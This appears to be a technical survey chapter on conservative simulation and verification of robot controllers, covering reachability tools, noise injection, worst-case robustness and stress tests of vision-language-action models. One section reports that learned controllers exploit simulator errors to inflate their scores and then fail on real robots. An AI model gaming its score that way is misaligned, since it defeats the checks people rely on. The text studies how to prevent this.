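How much a disturbance may vary affects both the result and the computing time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear category of a yearly friendly competition between verification programs. In one problem, a force of between 9,900 and 10,100 units pulls on the end of a beam. The force is unknown but constant in the easier version, and can change arbitrarily within that range in the harder one. For a beam model with 2,000 variables, the program CORA took 37 seconds with the constant force and 68 seconds with the changing one. JuliaReach, the other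 entrant, took 4 seconds and 869 seconds. Assuming a changing force is the cautious choice because it covers every constant force as well. However, it also covers forces that rise and fall in time with the beam's own vibration, which may never occur, so it can cause false alarms.

All of this assumes that the bounds on the disturbance are correct. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Rai, Meier and Shih (2020) point out that a set of safe states computed in advance can lead a robot into danger if the computation wrongly assumes that the dynamics are perfectly known. They propose starting with a conservative safe set and updating it as the robot gathers information about its own dynamics.

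A second way to reduce swelling is to split the starting set into cells, follow each one separately and combine the results. This works because small sets swell less. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of four variables gives 16 cells, and halving again gives 256.

Finally, the program can simulate a shorter period, which gives errors fewer steps to build up. A robot might check only the next two seconds and repeat the check as it moves. This is enough only if the check also shows that the robot can stop safely within those two seconds. Otherwise, the program may approve a state from which the robot can't avoid a collision a moment later.

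### Bounds from outside, samples from inside

Running an ordinary simulator 10,000 times from different starting states also produces a set of outcomes, all of which the model can reach. More runs cover the possible outcomes more densely, but no number of runs can rule out an outcome that they all missed. An enclosure includes every outcome the model can reach, but may also include some it can't.

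In one of the competition's problems, a spacecraft approaches another and may have to abort the manoeuvre at any time in the first 240 minutes. After an abort, it must not touch its target. Simulating an abort at every full minute would not show for certain what happens after an abort at 61.5 minutes. A set-based program treats the abort time as an interval and covers every moment in it.

If a sampled run hits the wall, the machine is therefore unsafe in the model, and if the enclosure stays clear of the wall, the machine is safe in the model. If the enclosure touches the wall but no sampled run does, the machine could be either safe or unsafe, and a conservative simulator has to report "unsafe".

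Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, combine sampling and enclosures for a car that brakes for an obstacle, with a neural network simulating its camera. They divided the possible starts, at distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. They sampled first, because sampling took the least computation, and confirmed an unsafe run in 3,464 cells. They counted the whole of each of these cells as unsafe, even though parts of it may be safe. Each of the other 6,536 cells remained unresolved until an enclosure showed that every run from it was safe.

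An earlier method had found all but one of the unsafe cells but had proved only 2,669 cells safe, leaving 38 per cent of the starts undecided. Settling those took almost all of the new study's 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors. For more than half of the safe cells, the program had to shorten the horizon from both ends. It computed forwards from the start to an intermediate step, worked backwards from the collision to find every state that could still lead to it, and showed that the two sets of states did not overlap.

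Other sets are guaranteed to lie inside the true one, and these help to test the programs themselves. For some of the competition's random problems, the organisers compute such an inner set and place an unsafe region so that it touches this set. The system can then reach that region, so a program that reports "safe" has made the mistake that enclosures are supposed to exclude.

### Margins built into an ordinary simulator

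Engineers used cautious simulation long before they could compute with star sets. A simulator that follows a single state can provide some of the same protection if the programmer shifts its values in the unfavourable direction beforehand.

Enlarging obstacles is the most common example. If a round robot has a radius of 30 centimetres and its position may be wrong by up to 5, the programmer can grow every obstacle by 35 centimetres and treat the robot as a point. If the point avoids the enlarged obstacles, the robot avoids the real ones. An 80-centimetre doorway then leaves a gap of only 10 centimetres for the point, and the 5-centimetre margin rules out some narrower routes that a precisely controlled robot could take.

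Enlarging an obstacle adds a safety margin only if the simulator uses the enlarged version for collision checks and the original for sensor readings. Suppose the controller brakes when its sensor measures 50 centimetres to the wall. If the programmer thickens the wall for the sensor too, the simulated robot brakes earlier and passes the test in exactly the same cases as it would with the thin wall.

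Programmers can tighten the requirement in the same way. In the spacecraft problem, the speed must stay below 0.055 metres per second in every direction, so the permitted velocities fill a circle when the two velocity components are plotted against each other. The competing programs replaced the circle with an octagon inside it, because straight edges are easier to check. If the octagon is regular and its corners lie on the circle, this lowers the speed limit by at most 8 per cent in any direction.

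Delays can be treated similarly. If the brakes take between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds to respond, the simulator can assume 0.2 every time, which adds 40 centimetres to the stopping distance at 2 metres per second. The longest delay is the worst case for a robot stopping at a wall. But a robot about to cross behind a passing forklift is safer the later it sets off, so a simulator that always assumes the longest delay may miss the collision.

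A programmer can also make a simulation more cautious by leaving out effects that would help. Without air resistance, for example, the simulated robot takes longer to stop than the real one. Gazebo's missing rolling resistance let a ball roll forever. That error was cautious for anyone who wanted to show that the ball would stay off a road, but dangerous for anyone who needed it to roll clear of the road.

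Even with the right requirement, a simulator can miss a crash, because the controller may respond to the effect the simulator leaves out. Suppose a controller chooses its braking strength from the robot's speed when braking starts, and keeps to it until the robot stops. Above 3 metres per second it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and below that speed it brakes at only 2 metres per second squared. In a simulator without air resistance, the robot starts braking at 3.1 metres per second and stops after about 0.96 metres. Air resistance has slowed the real robot to 2.9 metres per second, so it brakes gently and needs about 2.1 metres. If the wall is 1.5 metres away when braking starts, the simulated robot stops in time and the real one crashes, even though the simulator left out only an effect that slows the robot down.

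Leaving out a helpful effect is therefore safe only if a worse state always leads to a worse state later. Once the simulated robot is nearer the wall and faster than the real robot, it must stay nearer and faster until the simulation ends. A controller that reacts more strongly in worse states can break this rule. If nobody can show that the rule holds, the programmer can give the effect a range from zero to its largest plausible value and go back to computing with sets, which then include both the hard stop and the gentle one.

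### Enclosing what a camera might show

Simulating every possible outcome is harder when a controller works from camera images. A set of positions becomes a set of images with thousands of pixels each, and no equation gives the image a camera records at a given position. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) judged that reachability analysis does not scale straightforwardly to such controllers, so they aimed for a weaker result. Their program uses recent images to estimate the probability that, for example, a racing car will still be on the track some steps later, with a statistical limit on the error of these estimates.

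Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to enclosures in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They replaced the camera with a world model, here a small neural network that turns the physical state into a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels. The controller is also a neural network, so a program can bound the two together. The program starts with a box of states, bounds the images the world model could produce and the actions the controller could take in response, and then uses interval arithmetic on the equations of motion to find the next box. The researchers repeated this for 20 steps on four problems, including a car braking behind a stopped vehicle.

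They kept the sets small partly by leaving out random inputs. Earlier stand-ins for cameras were image generators that took a vector of random numbers to make their pictures varied. These numbers have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow their whole range, and the set of possible images becomes far larger than anything the camera would produce. Without them, the computed ranges for the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. (The margin is zero or more if a run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. A starting box is undecided when its range includes both kinds of value.)

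They also compared four ways of bounding the two networks. For the braking car, averaged over ten starting boxes, the results were:

| Method | Width of the range for the safety margin | Time per box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1.96 | 0.1 s |
| Linear bounds, fast version (LiRPA) | 0.62 | 1.9 s |
| Linear bounds, thorough version (CROWN) | 0.23 | 98 s |
| Star sets | 0.21 | 149 s |

The researchers chose the fast linear bounds because they also relied on splitting and needed thousands of calculations. They used sampled runs, which take little compute, to guess which undecided boxes contained both good and bad starts, and cut those boxes along the presumed boundary. Other undecided boxes contained only one kind of start, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. The researchers cut these along whichever variable most changed the controller's actions. In the problem of balancing a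 pole on a cart, this was often the cart's speed. The speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it shifts the cart in later images and so loosens the bounds on the controller's response.

Within 400 seconds on an ordinary processor, the method decided 96 and 99 per cent of the starting states in the two problems with two variables. In the two problems with four variables, it decided 92 per cent for the cart and pole but only 44 per cent for the braking car within 800 seconds. Plain intervals decided none of the cart-and-pole states in the same time, even with more than 130,000 attempts on smaller and smaller boxes, so splitting the boxes did not make up for the loose bounds.

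Geng and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the loop with the world model in it. When they compared this loop with the camera loop for the braking car, the two differed by about 4 per cent of the range of each variable. That figure is an average over 20 starts, so it does not bound the difference. The camera images treated as real for this problem also came from a driving simulator, CARLA. To apply the guarantee to a real car, engineers would need to bound the difference, for example by estimating a bound from data, and add that bound to the sets.

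The world model also produces only one image for each state, so the proof assumes that light and weather never change the picture. Removing meaningless random numbers eliminates images that no camera would record, but removing all variation is questionable because it also eliminates images that a real camera would record on a cloudy day.

Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation by giving their world model extra inputs for physical quantities such as lighting. Each input has a stated range, and the verifier allows its value to change from one image to the next. Using colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, they settled over 80 per cent of the 10,000 cells in 550 hours of computing, and nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed. They too trained and tested on simulated images, and they concede that there is no formal guarantee that the model matches the camera it replaces.

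### The size of system that the tools can handle

These camera problems have two to four physical variables, but programs can handle far more when the system is linear. The largest problem solved in the competition described by Althoff and colleagues models heat spreading through a block, with one variable per grid point. With 125,000 variables, CORA bounded the temperature at the centre in about 20 minutes. JuliaReach took 53 minutes and covered only the ends of the time steps, not the moments between them. Neither returned a result for a million variables, where the system's matrix alone would take up eight terabytes if written out in full.

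Developers often tune their programs for known problems, which ordinary users can't do. The organisers therefore also generate random systems that the developers haven't seen. CORA solved these systems with up to 5,000 variables, the largest size available, in 27 seconds.

The heat problem is as favourable as possible because the block has no controller, disturbance or contacts. The competition has separate categories for harder systems. Its report on nonlinear dynamics, also called *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), covers six programs and seven problems. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe four programs on 12 problems with machine-learned components such as neural-network controllers. *Verse* (2026) compares a tool of the same name with CORA and JuliaReach on six of the competition's problems. It measures the swelling directly by dividing the volume of the final set by that of the initial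 one. The tool solved all six problems, including nonlinear systems that switch between different equations.

Switching matters for robots because every contact changes the equations that apply. A wheel follows one set of equations while it is off the ground and another once it touches. If part of the predicted set has touched and part has not, the program must follow both cases. The gearbox problem in the linear category has the fewest continuous variables of all, but it is difficult because the set can meet several switching conditions at once. The same difficulty arises constantly when a robot hand holds a can with four fingertips. Each fingertip may stick, slip or lose contact, so an enclosure may have to follow 81 combinations from a single moment.

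## Injecting noise into inputs, forces and outputs

Following every combination of sticking and slipping contacts soon takes too much computing, so engineers who work with walking or grasping robots usually add random disturbances to an ordinary simulator, which follows one state at a time. This noise injection takes only a few lines of code and works with any physics engine. The amount of error it covers depends on where the noise enters and how long each random value lasts.

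Engineers can add noise while training a controller, to make it more robust, or while testing a finished one, to see whether it is safe. Most published experiments add noise during training and measure how well the controller then works on a real machine.

### Where the noise enters

| Placement | Example for a wheeled robot | Error it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The run begins a few centimetres from the intended spot | Imprecise knowledge of where things are |
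| Commands | Each wheel turns a little faster or slower than commanded | Imprecise motors |
| Applied forces | A random push acts on the body at every step | Gusts, bumps, and wrong values for friction or mass |
| Sensor readings | The distance sensor reads a little too long or too short | Sensor error |
| Predicted outcome | The simulator shifts the position it has just computed | Any error in the equations or the solver |

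The effect of noise depends on where it is injected. Sensor noise affects a robot's motion only through the controller's reactions. If a robot has locked its wheels in front of a wall and its controller can do nothing more to stop it, it skids just as far however noisy its distance sensor is. Sensor noise therefore can't substitute for a slippery floor, but random forces can to some extent, because they change the motion directly.

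Noise on the predicted outcome can imitate an error from any source, but a random shift may leave a wheel sunk into the floor, and the engine may then fling the robot upwards, much as PhysX flung the can out of the basket. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, recommend random forces to keep the simulated states physically realistic. The engine integrates these forces along with all the others, so it still applies its usual rules for contact.

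### How controllers exploit a simulator

The main argument for noise is that it makes exploiting simulator errors unreliable. A learning program tries thousands of controllers and keeps the ones with the highest scores. If an error in the simulator can raise the score, the search is likely to find it, because the score is computed the same way whether the physics is right or wrong. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) observe that learned behaviour is often specific to the simulator that produced it. Their remedy was to train over random physical parameters. With noise in the distance to a wall, a controller that succeeds only when the wall is exactly 12.4 centimetres away will score badly on average.

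In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator needs. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, and built a careful simulator of it from measurements of its motors and sensors. They then evolved small neural networks to control the robot, starting with random networks, scoring them, and repeatedly replacing poor ones with altered combinations of good ones. The two tasks were driving around without hitting obstacles and approaching a lamp.

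The simulator had no noise in some experiments, the amount measured on the real robot in others, and double that amount in the rest. The researchers ran the evolution five times for each task and noise level, copied the resulting 30 controllers to the real robot, and gave each two marks out of 10. The first was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and the second for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it. These are the averages:

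| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise scored best in every column. Each group had only five controllers, and the researchers themselves describe the marks as subjective, so the smaller differences mean little and the individual failures are more informative.

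One controller that had evolved without noise avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees. In the simulator, this kept it circling the arena indefinitely and gave it a high score. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit, and it ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

A lamp-seeking controller failed in the opposite way, because it depended on the simulator's extra noise. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side of the robot. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were barely lit and their signals were too weak to drive the wheels. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both signals over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forwards. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards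 the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

Doubling the noise was not a cautious choice for this controller, even though it made the simulated world harsher than the real one, because the controller depended on that harshness. Leaving out air resistance was likewise not cautious for the robot with two braking strengths.

In *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, Meeden (1998) advised, based on these experiments and an earlier study, that too much noise is better than too little, since learning programs may exploit false regularities. The 1995 scores support this for obstacle avoidance, where double noise produced a better match than no noise, but not for the lamp, where the match was slightly worse.

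### Jakobi's theory of what to randomise

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) turned these findings into a method for building simulators. Every simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest inaccurately, and the method addresses each problem with a different kind of randomness.

The designer first chooses a base set, the interactions between robot and surroundings that the controller is allowed to rely on, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The simulator has to model these, but only roughly. Anything else the program needs to run, but that has no counterpart in reality, is an implementation aspect. For example, a real sensor might return some value between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall. That range belongs to the base set, but the program still has to pick values within it, and always picking 7 would be an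 implementation aspect.

Jakobi's rule is to vary each implementation aspect so widely between trials that a controller can succeed only by ignoring it. The designer also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

A controller that consistently scores well across trials can't depend on anything that changes unpredictably between them, so it must be using the base set alone. It must also tolerate small errors in the base set, because each trial used a slightly different version of it. The controller should therefore also work on the real robot, since reality is just one more version.

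The noise has to vary between trials, because a controller can learn to use any noise that is present in every trial, however strong it is. Jakobi attributes the failures under double noise to this. The simulator redrew the noise constantly but always at the same strength, so the controllers had adapted to one unusually noisy world. He recommends changing the strength of the noise between trials as well.

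Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in a T-maze they give much the same readings as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi therefore simulated two separate corridors instead of a full maze. After the robot had travelled a certain distance along the first, he lifted it out and set it down facing the wall of the second. This differed noticeably from a real maze only in the stretch of wall behind the robot at the junction. When the sensors pointed there, the simulator returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others. It also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 centimetres and gave each wheel a speed error of up to 1 centimetre per second,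 fixed for the whole trial.

The evolved controller took the correct turn in all 60 runs on the real robot. Twenty of these runs were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

The second test used a camera-carrying robot that hung from a gantry and had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square. Lamps flickering at different frequencies lit the arena. Jakobi's program gave points on the white shapes a brightness of 14 or 15 and points on the dark walls any value from 0 to 13, without simulating the lighting. It changed how it chose values within these ranges from trial to trial. On the real robot, the controller succeeded in 195 of 200 runs. Earlier controllers evolved on the gantry robot itself were about 80 per cent reliable in good light and failed completely under the flickering lamps.

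These results are strong for such crude simulators, but they measure how well the robot performs a task. A success rate of 97.5 per cent is excellent for finding triangles but would not be for avoiding people. In three of the five failures, the robot had started to search for the triangle but ran out of time, and in another it drove into a wall for no apparent reason.

Another gap, which matters more for safety, is that the argument works only if the designer has identified every implementation aspect. Jakobi calls this the hardest part of the method, since many aspects are subtle by-products of the modelling. An aspect the designer misses gets no noise, so the controller can exploit it. The small variations in the base set must also be large enough to cover the model's actual errors, which the designer can only estimate. Jakobi presents the hypothesis as a proposed method and does not claim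 to have proved it.

If a designer adds too wide a range of noise to be safe, no controller succeeds and the evolution produces nothing usable. This happened in the gantry experiment, where the type of network that had worked on the real robot failed in run after run until Jakobi replaced it. *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues, 2022) found that more randomisation helped controllers transfer to a real robot arm but could also keep the learning program from finding a good controller.

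Jakobi's last example, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, needed no added variation. The robot has eight legs and sixteen motors, and predicting what happens when legs clash or the belly drags on the floor would be very hard. The simulator leaves both out and computes the robot's speed with a simple rule in which every leg contributes to the movement, even a raised one, though a leg contributes less the higher it is. The rule is false in general, but it is roughly right for the gait that earns a controller the best score, in which the legs swinging back into position are kept high and the pushing legs low.

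The simulator can thus be badly wrong about bad gaits as long as it never gives them a high score. This is close to being conservative, but Jakobi relied on the design of the scoring and did not prove that every bad gait scores badly. He reports that the controllers worked on the real robot but gives no measurements, because its legs had no position sensors. He also reports that a programming error for a time applied the penalty for instability at random, and that even then some evolved controllers walked perfectly well, so the task evidently tolerated a good deal of error.

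### A steady push and a random one

Many engineers hope that noise will cover errors in the model that they have not identified. A simple calculation shows when this fails.

Suppose the simulator assumes a level floor, but the real floor drops by one centimetre in every metre. The slope gives a freely rolling robot an extra acceleration a of about 0.1 metres per second squared. After a time t, this displaces the robot by ½at², which is about 5 metres after 10 seconds.

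Now suppose the engineer tries to cover unknown errors by adding a random acceleration with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of the same size, 0.1 metres per second squared, and redraws it every tenth of a second. Each draw changes the speed by about 1 centimetre per second, forwards or backwards, and most of these changes cancel out, as they did when the programmer redrew the floor's friction at every step. If σ is the standard deviation and Δ the time between draws, the typical displacement is

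σ √(Δt³/3),

or about 0.6 metres after 10 seconds. A displacement of 5 metres is nearly nine times as large. If the noise follows a bell curve, fewer than one run in 10¹⁷ will drift that far down the slope, so no practical number of test runs would reveal the problem.

The mismatch gets worse with time because the effect of the slope grows with t² and that of the noise only with t^1.5. After 100 seconds, the slope's effect is 500 metres and the noise's is 18 metres.

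A controller that uses the robot's measured position to correct its course reduces both effects but not the mismatch between them. Suppose it accelerates the robot back towards its target at 1 metre per second squared for every metre of error, with just enough damping to prevent overshooting. The slope then holds the robot 10 centimetres from its target permanently, whereas the random pushes typically move it by less than 2 centimetres.

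The repair is to let each random value last longer. With the same standard deviation of 0.1, the typical displacement after 10 seconds depends heavily on how often the simulator draws a new value:

| New value drawn every | Typical displacement after 10 s |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.6 m |
| 1 s | 1.8 m |
| 5 s | 4.0 m |
| 10 s (one draw for the whole run) | 5.0 m |

The first two rows also show a risk in shortening the time step to make the simulator more accurate. If the simulator redraws the noise at every step, the shorter step weakens it by a factor of about three, even though the noise settings stay the same.

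If the simulator draws the noise once per run, about a third of runs contain a steady push at least as strong as the slope's, and half of those pushes act in the same direction as the slope's. A few dozen test runs would then be likely to show the problem. Correlated noise, which drifts gradually from one value to the next, falls between the extremes and suits disturbances such as wind.

Holding a value constant only partly solves the problem, because the value must have the same form as the real error. A constant push can imitate a slope but not friction, which reverses whenever the robot does. Random runs can also miss rare combinations of values. If a crash requires six independent held values to lie in the worst tenth of their ranges at once, only one run in a million will meet that condition.

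Noise can also be correlated between sensors. Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart and recorded them for a minute. In a room with the lamps off and the shades drawn, their fluctuations had a correlation of 98 per cent, because both were responding to the same changes in the light. Simulators usually give each sensor independent noise, which a controller can reduce by averaging several sensors. Averaging doesn't reduce an error the sensors share, so independent noise can be too mild. It can also be too harsh, because a shared error disappears when the controller subtracts one reading from another.

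Meeden compared the two kinds of noise on a Khepera robot that had to keep facing a light. She evolved controllers in simulation and then briefly continued the evolution on the real robot, ten times for each kind. With 5 per cent noise, the final score on the real robot was 0.795 if the sensors shared part of the noise, the more realistic case, and 0.763 if they didn't, a small but statistically significant difference. With 10 per cent noise, the two did about equally well. Before any evolution on the real robot, the transferred controllers showed no significant advantage from shared noise at either level.

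### The worst disturbance within a bound

Engineers can use random noise to estimate how often things go wrong. They can instead set a limit on the disturbance and calculate the worst it could do. For the rolling robot, the worst case with accelerations of up to 0.1 metres per second squared is a steady push in one direction, which displaces it by 5 metres. Rapidly changing noise almost never produces such a push. The result is conservative if the real disturbance stays within the limit. The set-based programs compute this kind of worst case for whole systems.

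A controller can use the same idea while it runs. Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning, or CARRL, is an addition to controllers that choose among a few actions with a neural network. The network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s. An ordinary controller trusts its sensors and takes the action with the highest value. CARRL assumes that the true state may lie anywhere within a distance ε of the measured one. It calculates a lower bound on the value of each action over that whole region and takes the action whose lower bound is highest:

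choose the a that maximises Q_low(a), where Q_low(a) ≤ Q(s, a) for every s within ε of the measurement.

Suppose a robot can pass close to an obstacle or go round it. Passing close earns a reward of 10 if the obstacle is where the sensor places it and −10 if it is 20 centimetres nearer. Going round earns 7 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the obstacle is nearer one time in ten, passing close averages 8 and going round averages 6.9, so a controller trained on average reward will pass close. CARRL compares the worst-case rewards, −10 and 6, and goes round.

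*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a test on a simulated cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. An ordinary controller lasted 199 steps with perfect readings and 141 with noisy ones, and CARRL raised the noisy figure to 180. But CARRL used an ε of 0.05, while the noise had a stated size of 0.25. If both are on the same scale, many true states lay outside the region that CARRL considered, so its guarantee did not cover the measured improvement.

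CARRL's guarantee also covers only the neural network's output, which is an estimate learned in a simulator. If the network overestimates an action's value in every state within ε, the lower bound is too high. The method also handles only errors in the controller's observations. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves disturbance forces as an open question, and identifies a precise description of the uncertainty as the key to how well such methods work.

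Setting ε too large for the sake of safety can make a system fail at its task. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, a robot that allowed for too much uncertainty avoided its goal as well as the obstacle. Michael Everett, one of the algorithm's developers, says in IEEE Spectrum's *To Learn To Deal With Uncertainty, This AI Plays Pong* that there is "definitely a limit" to how much uncertainty the algorithm can allow for before it becomes too conservative.

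Too much caution can even weaken the guarantee itself. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies controllers trained to be risk-averse. Some risk aversion generally raised the performance the researchers could certify under disturbed readings, especially under strong disturbances, but too much lowered it again.

### Random forces on real robots

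Current practice relies far more on random forces than on worst cases. Valassakis and colleagues gave the basic method, random force injection, its first thorough test. In simplified form, a physics engine solves

M(q) · dv/dt + c(q, v) = τ + F + f

at every step. Here q and v are the positions and velocities of all the moving parts, M describes their masses, c collects terms such as gravity, τ is the motors' torque and F stands for contact and other outside forces. Random force injection adds the last term, f, which the program draws afresh at each step from a range centred on zero.

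The researchers compared random forces with the usual practice of varying the simulator's physical parameters, on a real robot arm that had to reach for a target, push an object and slide an object. Varying the parameters meant setting ranges for 31 to 67 quantities, depending on the task, including some obscure physics engine settings. Random forces needed only 7 to 13. With little time allowed for tuning, random forces worked at least as well.

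This seems to conflict with the rolling robot, where rapidly changing forces covered almost none of a steady error. Valassakis and colleagues suggest an explanation. The random forces push the simulated robot into many different states, which are meant to include those the real robot will reach. A controller that has learned to recover from a state can do so whatever caused it. Training can therefore succeed with the wrong kind of disturbance, but the kind matters in a test, which has to predict how far the real error will push the machine.

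The researchers in this study also based the forces partly on measurements. They ran the same fixed program on the real arm and the simulated one, and adjusted the noise until the two sets of paths varied by similar amounts.

Later versions of random force injection add a random offset that stays the same for a whole run. *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to imitate human movement, uses one called extended random force injection. It applies this offset and a random torque that changes at every step to each of 23 joints. *HiLo* also delays the controller's commands, because random torques don't reproduce the slow response of real motors.

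Many real errors depend on what the robot is doing, which even a steady offset doesn't capture. For example, the torque lost in a gearbox changes with speed, and the give in a foot changes with load. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha et al. (2025) therefore use neural networks to generate disturbances that vary with the robot's state. They argue that this covers structural errors, which varying a simulator's parameters cannot cover.

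The 2026 version, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, reports tests in a simulator with randomly varied physics. Controllers trained with extended random force injection succeeded in 82.3 per cent of 2,048 runs, and in 77.9 per cent when the physics varied more widely. Those trained with state-dependent disturbances succeeded in 99.7 and 98.4 per cent under the same two conditions.

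The researchers then had the real robot, TOCABI, walk on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. They had trained several controllers with each method, starting from different random numbers. Every controller trained only on varied parameters fell. Some of those trained with extended random force injection crossed the mat, while others fell or veered off. All of those trained with state-dependent disturbances crossed. The test used one mat and a handful of controllers, so it can't establish how often such a robot would fall, but the methods ranked in the same order as in simulation.

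### Stress tests of vision-language-action models

*Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, September 2026) directly tested whether simple noise can represent the errors of real robots. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot arm. Researchers had tested how well these models withstand imprecise movement by adding random noise to the gripper's commanded motion. The paper objects that real errors arise in the joints, depend on the arm's pose and recent movements, and affect the gripper differently depending on which joint is at fault.

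They built a simulated benchmark, RoboStress, that puts four kinds of error where they arise:

- Friction in each joint is strongest near zero speed, so small movements tend to stick.
- The arm's controller misjudges the weight it has to hold up, which leaves an unwanted torque on every joint.
- Worn gears have play (backlash), so after a change of direction the motor turns a little before the arm follows.
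- The joints give under load like a damped spring.

Seven scenarios combine these errors to imitate a heavy payload, changes in temperature, and wear in some or all of the joints. At full strength, friction doubles, the play in the gears increases to 15 times its normal value, joint stiffness falls to a fifth of normal, and the error in the supported weight quadruples.

The researchers tested two published models, π0 and π0.5, on 40 tasks from LIBERO. They compared the original models with versions trained under Gaussian noise on the gripper's commands and with versions trained by a method called RobustVLA, which searches for the most harmful disturbance within a small bound. They also tested a method of their own that corrects the model while it works. It measures the difference between the commanded and the actual movement, and adjusts the network so that later commands allow for it. The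 table gives success rates in per cent:

| | Original | Gaussian noise | RobustVLA | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no added errors | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| π0.5, average of seven scenarios | 49.1 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| π0, no added errors | 91.1 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| π0, average of seven scenarios | 41.7 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

The errors roughly halved the success rates, and training under noise recovered almost none of the loss. With a heavy payload, training with Gaussian noise lowered π0's success rate from 42.3 per cent to 32.0. Searching for the worst disturbance did not help either, because the search covered the wrong set of disturbances. The set may have had the wrong shape or been too small, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

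When the researchers applied the errors to π0 one at a time, the misjudged weight did the most damage. The success rate was 21.1 per cent with that error, 36.8 with friction, 68.0 with play in the gears and 74.1 with flexible joints. The misjudged weight is also the error most like the sloping floor, because it pushes in the same direction for as long as the arm holds its pose. The success rates are only loosely comparable, because the strengths of the four errors are not necessarily equivalent.

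To check the benchmark against reality, the team had a real arm carry a bowl with a kilogram of weights in it and recorded how far the arm strayed from its unloaded path. The deviation rose once the arm had grasped the bowl. The heavy-payload scenario reproduced this rise, and its deviations were closer to the real ones than those from Gaussian noise. But the comparison favored the scenario, because the researchers had first adjusted it to match these recordings, while the Gaussian noise kept a standard size.

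They also ran both models on two real arms, one new and one a year old, with 100 attempts for each combination of model, arm and method. The original models succeeded in 38 to 43 per cent of attempts and the self-correcting versions in 71 to 76. Lee and colleagues caution that such gains do not guarantee safety. RobustVLA reached 47 to 52 per cent, 7 to 11 percentage points above the original models. In the simulated scenarios it had shown an average gain of less than 1 point for π0.5 and a loss of about 3 for π0, so the stress test underestimated how much this method would help on the real arms.

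## Taking the worst outcome over a range of parameters

A parameter sweep is a deliberate search for dangerous combinations of parameter values, which random runs find only by chance. The engineer states a range for each uncertain parameter, runs the simulator at many values within those ranges and keeps the worst result. The method requires no probabilities and works with any physics engine that lets the user set the friction or the mass.

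### Worst, mean and tail scores

Let Θ be the range of the parameters θ, and let J(θ) be the harm in a run with those parameters, a number that is larger the worse the run goes. The worst-case score is

J_worst = max J(θ) over all θ in Θ.

If this score is within the permitted limit, the real harm is too, provided that the true parameters lie in Θ, the equations are right, and the search found the maximum.

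Two other scores are common. The mean score averages J over the range, which requires a probability for each parameter value. The tail score averages only the worst few per cent of outcomes. It comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Take the robot that locks its wheels at 2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient μ between 0.3 and 0.7, and let the harm be its stopping distance. If every value of μ is equally likely, the scores are:

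| Score | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Mean | 43 cm |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 64 cm |
| Worst case | 68 cm |

If the wall is 66 centimetres away, the robot passes on the first two scores and fails on the third, although it crashes in only about 2 per cent of the range.

The worst-case score depends on where the range ends. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* that if the range includes conditions in which every controller fails, all controllers get the same low score. They therefore compared controllers by the area under the curve of performance against friction or mass. This is a reasonable way to rank controllers, but it can't show that a controller is safe, because good results on easy floors make up for bad ones on slippery floors.

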